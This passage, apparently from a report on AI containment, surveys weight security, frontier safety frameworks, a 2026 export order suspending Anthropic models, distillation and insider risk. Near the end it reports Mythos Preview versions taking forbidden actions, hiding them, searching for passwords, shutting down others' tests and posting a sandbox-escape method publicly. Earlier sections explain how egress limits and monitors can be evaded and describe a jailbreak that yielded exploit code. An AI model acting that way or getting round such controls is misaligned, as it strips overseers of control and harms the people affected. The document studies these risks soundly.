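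The treatment of employees was more contentious. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded anyone who had permanent access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. It still covered other employees, but they would find the weights harder to steal. ASL-3 was therefore close to RAND's SL3 in the outside attackers it covered, but weaker against insiders.

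Anthropic argued that the danger from ASL-3 models came from large numbers of people using them without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The second argument is weak on its own, because one employee who published the weights could give everyone a model without safeguards, and a developer can't recall published weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic's case therefore depends on such a theft being very unlikely, which the number of employees with access only partly determines.

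Although the standard excluded these insiders, Anthropic planned controls on them in October 2024, and its policy page still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a physical security device and get a colleague's approval, and the permission would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to leave fake weights where an intruder might find them and set off an alarm by trying to take them. The early writers on boxing had proposed similar honeypots to catch a hostile machine.

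Anthropic gave a different reason for excluding insiders from the threats its ASL-3 Security Standard covered when models could automate AI research. It said the danger from these models generally did not depend on stolen weights, but involved AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". That is a good reason not to worry about thieves, but it also means that the standard, which the policy required for such models, did little about the main danger they posed.

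### Twenty gigabytes a day

One of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. Such a limit slows a thief and a model trying to escape equally. If the weights fill two terabytes and the developer lets no more than 20 gigabytes a day out of the data centre, either would need at least 100 days to copy them out, which gives the developer time to notice.

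Text is small enough to fit under such a limit. A 1,000-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so 20 gigabytes has room for more than three million of them. A developer with hundreds of millions of users, or one whose model produces video, would send out more than that and might therefore set a separate limit for each group of servers.

If each data centre has its own limit, a thief who gets into several at once can copy the weights faster. Suppose ten data centres hold the same weights and each can send out 20 gigabytes a day. A thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in ten days. A thief who could compress the weights to a tenth of their size would also need ten days, even at a single site. Doing both would take one day. The developer therefore has to base the limit on the smallest useful copy and the largest number of sites a thief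 could use at once, which means allowing far less traffic than the 100-day figure suggests.

Thieves and models also have different ways around the limit. A burglar can carry out a disk without using the network, which a model can't do unless it persuades someone to help. But if the model works as an agent with an administrator's permissions, it may be able to raise the limit or turn off the alarm. Requiring two people to approve such a change protects against both thieves and models, as long as both approvers are human. If one AI agent proposes the change and another copy of the same model approves it, the developer no longer has two independent checks.

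Even a perfect limit would apply only to data that leaves. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company, Anthropic (2025) listed self-exfiltration separately from a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company without authorisation. For example, it might start a copy of itself on an unmonitored spare server. The weights never cross the boundary, so the copying does not count towards the 20 gigabytes.

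A limit on outgoing data keeps the weights from leaving, but it does not prevent a model from doing harm with the tools it is allowed to use. A command that deletes a database can fit into 100 bytes. An agent that writes software for its developer can add a hidden flaw, and one that analyses safety experiments can change the results. Agents can do this through the same files and connections they use for legitimate work.

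*Guillotine* (2025), by the computer scientists James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, proposes a barrier designed to contain the model itself. Protection against theft keeps attackers away from the weights, whereas Guillotine treats the model as the attacker, one that is already running on the processor and may be probing the hardware for weaknesses. The design therefore separates the model from the hardware and software that supervise it, which protection against theft alone would not require. It also adds physical emergency measures, such as a mechanism that disconnects the network cables.

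### Separate safeguards for users and models

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also changed how they dealt with self-replication. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, made "model autonomy" one of four tracked risk categories in December 2023, partly because a model needs autonomy to copy itself out of the company. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research, which had no thresholds requiring specific safeguards.

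Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. The first version, of May 2024, included a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented computers, but the second version, of February 2025, did not. Within about six months, all three companies had stopped treating the ability to replicate as sufficient reason alone for stronger barriers.

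OpenAI's 2025 framework still plans for misaligned models. It has separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models, and treats the security of model weights as a third subject. To stop malicious users, OpenAI trains the model to resist jailbreaks, monitors its use and gives more access to people it trusts. To guard against a misaligned model, OpenAI can show that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm on its own, that it reliably follows instructions and human values, or that people and software can catch what it does wrong. OpenAI can also confine the model by designing the surrounding system to give it few ways to do harm. A model at the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level, which Astra reached in cybersecurity in 2026, also needs them during development.

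Google DeepMind's second version added a section on "deceptive alignment", in which a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. The first safeguard was software that would monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of this. DeepMind acknowledged that such monitoring would no longer be enough if models learned to reason in ways the software could not follow. The third version, of September 2025, extended DeepMind's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

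To guard against theft, Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale of security levels (SL). The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that reached its thresholds for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Models that could do AI research got higher levels because a thief could use them to build more dangerous models.

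Separating the safeguards keeps a developer from presenting good protection against thieves as an answer to misalignment. But somebody then has to notice when one control serves both purposes. A security team that thinks only about thieves might give an AI agent permanent access to the weights for maintenance, although it would never give an employee that much access. The standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not name an AI system among the attackers it covered, so a team that relied on its list alone could make this mistake.

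### The model as an insider

Anthropic abandoned its system of future safety levels in February 2026, when it published the third version of its policy. Its current protections are still called ASL-3, but for more dangerous models it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate entries for weapons and misaligned AI. For weapons, developers should show that neither customers nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misaligned AI, they should show that their systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

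The recommended measures for misaligned AI include restricting what models can reach inside the company, reviewing the code they write, monitoring their behaviour and looking for evidence about whether they tend to deceive people. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whom it describes as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Its 2023 sketch of ASL-4 similarly considered that the model might help a thief. By 2026, however, Anthropic was more concerned about what the model might do with its position inside the company, such as manipulating how its successors are trained.

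Weight security gradually became part of the defence against misaligned models too. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed controls against theft among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. It discussed self-exfiltration separately, as one of eight ways a model might commit or benefit from sabotage, and rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The August *Risk Report* (2026) listed weight security among the "blocking interventions" against misalignment, alongside sandboxes and the review of code changes. Anthropic had returned to its 2023 view that the same controls could address both theft and escape, but it no longer called those controls containment. In its July policy, it applied the word to the danger instead, and wrote of showing that "catastrophic risk is contained".

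Sandboxes matter because a model can do damage outside the company without taking its weights with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems over the internet. A limit of 20 gigabytes a day on outbound data would not have prevented these incidents.

### Recommending SL4

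For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive. This goes well beyond the ASL-3 standard of 2025, which did not cover threats from far more junior insiders.

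But SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, not part of Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, which it had started by April. It wrote that it could not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unless others did too, because a careful developer that paused would fall behind and the least careful ones would set the pace.

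That argument has some force for theft. If several companies have similar models, a state that can't get into one company can steal from another, so the world gains little if only one is well guarded. The required level of security also depends on who might attack. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible system of shared safety rules would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. The argument is weaker for misalignment. A model that can't escape its sandbox at Anthropic can't try again from a competitor's systems, so confining it reduces the danger whatever other companies do.

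Outside opinion of the change was mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the attention to insiders and the reference to SL4, but saw nothing in the policy likely to bind Anthropic in any important way.

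The leading developers' claims about their security are difficult to compare. Anthropic says it meets a standard of its own that is close to RAND's SL3 for most outside attackers. Google DeepMind's framework assigns RAND levels to future abilities, which shows the security it considers appropriate but not what it has achieved. OpenAI's framework describes types of control, such as access management and secure software development, instead of using RAND's scale. An outsider would need an independent test of each company's defences to tell which companies a particular attacker could steal weights from.

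On 30 November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company might wait longer if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause whenever a model was about to outgrow the company's containment measures. By 2026 the policy required a delay only in certain competitive situations and otherwise left the decision to the company.

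## Denying AI to rival companies and states

Anthropic promised so little about security because it believed a careful developer that paused would fall behind. Another way to avoid falling behind is to hold rivals back. Denying them models, research or computer chips restricts access at the level of companies and countries, and some supporters of this approach also call it containment.

### Containing a technology

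*The Coming Wave* (2023), by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The book covers synthetic biology as well as AI. Its "containment problem" is that technologies tend to spread widely and have effects that nobody can predict or control. The first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible".

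Suleyman's idea of containment includes both confining AI and restricting access to it. He proposed a large programme of safety research, audits to check that safety measures work, and export controls to slow the technology down. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, he thought such controls could work "for some period of time and in some areas". He did not expect an AI with its own agenda to become a problem for several years.

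Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about China. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he urged American companies to protect their model weights and "algorithmic secrets" (the technical breakthroughs behind the models) from the Chinese state. He guessed that stealing the secrets would help China as much as a computing cluster at least ten times larger, whereas American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese developers' computing costs. He wanted disconnected data centres guarded like military bases, and close monitoring of the few dozen people who need to know the details of each breakthrough. He added that security is also the first line of defence against a misaligned AI, because a developer can test a dangerous system in a disconnected cluster.

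*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that keeping secrets from a superpower is implausible. Trying would take years, and American companies would lose much of their staff, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of them. The paper instead proposes denying AI to "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and might require chips that switch themselves off in countries where they aren't allowed. Companies would guard their models' weights well enough to keep a rich terrorist group from stealing them. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

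Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the United States and China. Each country could sabotage a project that threatened to give the other a monopoly on superintelligence, so neither would dare to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their strategy with the Cold War policy of containment, but they also use "containment" for limits on AI systems themselves, including boxing.

### What a lead can buy

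These proposals are mostly about people, but they are also meant to protect against loss of control. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2017 about openness.

Denial could also reduce the number of projects trying to build superintelligence. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of one, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. With three projects it would be about 14%. However, the projects that can't get chips are not necessarily the reckless ones, and denial may make the remaining projects more reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. If the risk at each of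 the three projects rose to 16%, the chance that at least one lost control would again be about 40%.

As with Bostrom's argument, the time helps only if the leader spends it on safety, and a country can lead without any one of its companies being far ahead. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps yet in cybersecurity ability from two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies were months ahead of the best open-weight models, but neither was far ahead of the other. An American company that slows down for safety loses ground to its American competitors first, however far behind China is. Alignment work faces the same problem Aschenbrenner saw with security, where a measure that slows one company by 10% may hurt it commercially even if the country would gain from every company adopting it.

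Anthropic used some of its lead for safety, but mostly to prevent misuse. While it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, its partners repaired software. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. The six-week delay it announced in November 2026 is better evidence that a developer will use a lead for protection. But Anthropic chose that delay itself, and an export control would not have required it.

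Denial is also only one way to gain time. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of his essays, argues that he gave too little thought to a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government tried denying access to a particular model in June 2026. On 2 June the White House published an executive order that provided for voluntary government previews of powerful models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

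Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about what this meant. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

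At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

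Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, called the jailbreak narrow and said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a flaw of this kind, no developer could release anything new.

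On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was still unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government's concerns. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same attack code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has not published evidence that would refute these results.

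During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities that other tools lack, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. The jailbreak that caused the shutdown would score very low on the first criterion.

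None of this work concerned a model with aims of its own. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment". By this Lutnick meant alignment with the interests of the United States.

Politics may also have influenced the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Some critics blamed Anthropic's own publicity. The security researcher Peter Girnus said of the company's warnings about Mythos, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (Kahn,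 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

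The order covered people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to U.S. citizens and permanent residents.

The rule plainly covers an engineer who handles the weights, but a customer who types a question never receives them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat the model's answer as a release of the model. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly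 cover it.

The government could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because customers can copy its abilities by distillation. The essay answers by comparing AI to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source, but the deemed-export rule still leaves out object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for AI if it doesn't count for object code.

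Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be an export, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That would justify controlling some answers, but blocking every foreign user would be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and the dispute was over whether they could.

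The Commerce Department also cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to every country. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four members of the House asked the department to explain this and to say whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard. A company sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later.

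### Nationality as a safeguard

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order barred a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal, and a hacker abroad could log in with a stolen American account. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models. Anthropic's vetted-user tier was a better test because access depended on what people needed the model for, but the order overrode it. Partners who used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access for at least two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer.

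Restricting accounts doesn't prevent theft of a model's weights, because a thief doesn't need an account. Barring foreign employees removes some people whom a foreign government might pressure through relatives who live there, but it doesn't stop citizens from taking bribes or hackers from breaking in without an insider's help.

The nationality test is useless against misalignment, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its permissions will do so regardless of their nationality. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models inside the company, even though a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm there.

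The order did exclude their foreign colleagues, some of whom might have been working on safety. Researchers who were neither citizens nor permanent residents could no longer run the model, so a team investigating why a model hides its mistakes might have had to finish without some of its members. Rozenshtein noted that a ban could exclude researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak itself. A lasting ban might also lead foreign researchers to work for the rivals it was meant to hold back. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

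### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival with an ordinary account copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The resulting model has different weights but behaves somewhat like the original.

Suppose a company opens 1,000 accounts and asks 50 questions a day from each. After 30 days it has 1.5 million answers. At six kilobytes each, they take up about nine gigabytes, less than half the 20-gigabyte daily limit on outgoing data described earlier. No single account looks unusual, so the developer has to notice that the accounts are working together.

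Developers can also make a model's answers less useful. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 had classifiers to detect attempted distillation and also gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. A safety researcher with an honest reason to ask would get the worse answer too.

Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities through systematic questioning, a practice known as distillation. The argument intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a start-up with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet, and early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that distillation from Claude, probably mainly from Fable, clearly explained part of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it.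 Fable had by then been on sale for only a few weeks in total, before and after the shutdown.

Other observers gave Moonshot more credit. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who said the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, agreed. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small and very talented team whose research made up for much of its shortage of computing power.

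These views are compatible, since a model can be partly distilled and still get most of its ability from its makers' own work. The public evidence can't show how much each contributed, though Anthropic's logs and Moonshot's training data might. This matters for policy because tighter control of accounts would slow a company that depends on distillation but not one that depends on its own research. Export controls on chips have a similar gap because, as Patel pointed out, Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

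Those controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to give their models away, because a company that lacks the chips to run its model for millions of users loses less by letting them run it themselves. Ball was surprised that the Chinese government allowed the releases. He attributed most of it to officials underestimating the risks of AI, and the rest to the shortage of chips for serving customers.

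### How long denial lasts

Once someone releases a comparable open-weight model, anyone can download the capability a developer or government was withholding. The lag between closed and open models therefore roughly measures how long denial works.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla, which favours open models, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared scores on a fixed general benchmark, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*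 summarises his comparison in Japanese.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

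The estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show a trend. AISI did find with its own tests that the lag had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months, where it stood through most of 2025. The lag also depends on when it is measured. At release, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Among the other models Raschka examined, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

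Public benchmarks may overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Thezvi argues that progress has sped up, so a four-month lag now represents a larger difference in ability than it used to.

If the October estimate for cybersecurity applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, a comparable open model would have been due between early October and early November. AISI warned against extrapolating this way, because open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. But open models can already do some of the work that worried Anthropic. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the patches, for about $1,000 per attack. Attacking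 a patched flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, because the patch shows where to look.

Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. A state could buy these chips, but a lone criminal would have to rent them, so denying access to a model holds back poor attackers somewhat longer than rich ones.

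### Resilience as the alternative

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments can't reliably keep powerful AI from spreading, because the knowledge for building it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. The essay also argues that trying would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile. If everyone depended on a few controlled models, one failure would affect them all, and if a dangerous model leaked, people would have built few other defences.

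They preferred resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm no matter who has the technology. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse to make a dangerous sequence even if the customer got the design from an open-weight model. Software makers can fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

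The June order supports the charge of brittleness, because one letter to one company cut off customers around the world within hours, including people using Mythos 5 for defence. It also supports the worry about power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving from open politics into national security, where fewer people can question them. A better law could fix much of this by setting criteria and allowing appeals, but somebody would still have to decide who gets access.

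Hendrycks and colleagues share some of these concerns. They reject a single government project with a monopoly on superintelligence, and accept that denial is not a permanent solution. They object to relying on resilience because many defences are slow to put in place. Power stations and water plants may run software with known flaws for years because the operators can't switch it off or its maker has gone out of business. Defenders have to repair every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. The problem is worse in biology, where an engineered virus can spread long before anyone develops a vaccine. They think denial gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

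This reply is strongest for biological weapons, where defences take longest to build and one successful attack could kill millions. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where open models are only months behind and defenders need capable models themselves. In both cases, the time gained helps only if people build the defences before it runs out. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States, told organisations to prepare because these cyber abilities could no longer be limited to well-meaning users.

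Resilience also gives some protection against misaligned AI, while denying AI to foreigners or rivals does not. A patched server is harder to break into, whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped from an American company's test. Resilience gives less protection against a superintelligence, which might find flaws that no defender had thought to fix.

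## Dangers inside the developer and the return of confinement

Export orders, identity checks and guarded server rooms help keep outsiders away from a model, but the developer's own staff have access to it before anyone else. Even if a developer kept out every outsider, the model could still be misaligned, and the people in charge of it could still misuse it.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers' safety policies relied too heavily on tests shortly before public release. By then a thief might have copied the model, an employee might have misused it, or a misaligned model might have spent months working on the company's systems. METR wanted developers to test earlier, monitor internal use and tell outsiders more about what they had built. On this argument, withholding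 a model from the public removes only the risk from customers, and the other risks last as long as the developer keeps and uses the model.

Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, examined internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It worried mainly that developers would use their best models to do AI research. A misaligned model could write the training code for its successor and hide a flaw that gives the successor the same aims. Because the successor is more capable, the company might then give it more of the research and check less of its work. After several rounds, people might no longer be able to correct the system, and nobody outside the company would have seen a product that could alert them. The same process could give one company enormous power without the public or the government noticing.

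Apollo compared AI with other dangerous industries, where regulation often begins well before a product reaches the market. It recommended that companies set rules for who may use an internal model and for what, look for signs of scheming, and share some information with governments. The scenario deserves more weight the more research the models do and the less carefully people check it. In 2025 that was mostly a forecast, but by April 2026 Anthropic was using its strongest model heavily for coding and generating data, sometimes with little human involvement.

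### Leaders with their own AI workforce

A model that does exactly what it is told could still help its owner seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Coups have always required help from soldiers, officials and engineers, and many fail because those people refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, plotters need far fewer people to cooperate.

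The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials or soldiers with personally loyal AI systems. The executives of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model and then sell it to the government and the army, which would then rely on a system loyal to somebody else. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, hacking or strategy, and use it before anyone else has a defence.

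When a developer withholds a powerful model from the public to stop hackers, its own leaders are among the few people who can use it, and they are more likely to become the only ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing strong capabilities with several independent groups, such as different parts of government, so that each can check the others. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties, and protect the training process from tampering by senior staff.

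A developer's leaders can suspend any confinement. Monitoring works better against a junior employee than against an executive who can switch the monitor off. Training a model to refuse harmful requests works only if nobody keeps a version without that training, but developers keep such versions for testing.

No public evidence shows that anyone has tried this. To succeed, they would need AI that could replace people in jobs it can't yet do, and an army would have to adopt it. No leading American company was far ahead of the others in 2026, so a group inside one of them would probably have faced rivals with similar models. That protection would disappear if one company automated its research and secretly got far ahead, which is the situation Apollo feared.

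### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing because of what hackers might do with it. The company's own staff had been using the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that early signs in training had worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. Staff wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

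Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by essentially every measure it had, but also considered it its greatest alignment-related risk so far. To explain this, the company compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs.

For example, suppose an older model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and a new one does so once in 40,000. If staff give the new model ten times as many tasks, it will take two and a half times as many harmful actions. Each may also do more damage, because the new model is better at getting around obstacles and fewer people are watching.

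Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic did not think the model had hidden goals, but it had seen the model take forbidden actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had concealed what they did. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the things Anthropic feared, such as tampering with safety research. Anthropic therefore could not base its low rating on limits to the model's access. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought tolerable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

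Anthropic withheld the model mostly because of concerns about misuse, but the risk update deliberately leaves out intentional misuse. Withholding the model reduced the risk from customers but not the risk from the model already running throughout the company, and Anthropic addressed these two dangers in separate documents.

### An email in the park

In the best-known incident in the system card, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview a sandboxed computer and told it to try to escape and message the researcher in charge. The model got out and reached the wider internet. The researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating lunch in a park. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

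*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) mentions the email as an example of a model gaining unauthorised access, but leaves out that Anthropic had told the model to escape. Such tests check whether a sandbox can hold a model that is trying to get out, and this sandbox could not. The result doesn't show that Mythos Preview would have tried to escape without the instruction. The model also did not reach its own weights, so it could not have copied itself elsewhere. The public posts are more worrying, because they went beyond the model's instructions and could have helped real attackers.

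Other incidents happened without any instruction to escape. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) lists several from the system card. One early version published internal code against its user's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single test, also shut down other people's tests. Some versions searched for passwords or tried to hide what they had done. Nearly all the severe cases involved earlier versions, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved.

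Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue that policymakers were wrong to treat Mythos Preview only as a hacking tool, and should also ask what such a model does when given a hard goal, some freedom and rules that nobody fully enforces. They note that the 24-hour review did not catch the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. Anthropic had found it hard to reproduce long tasks on a network in so short a time.

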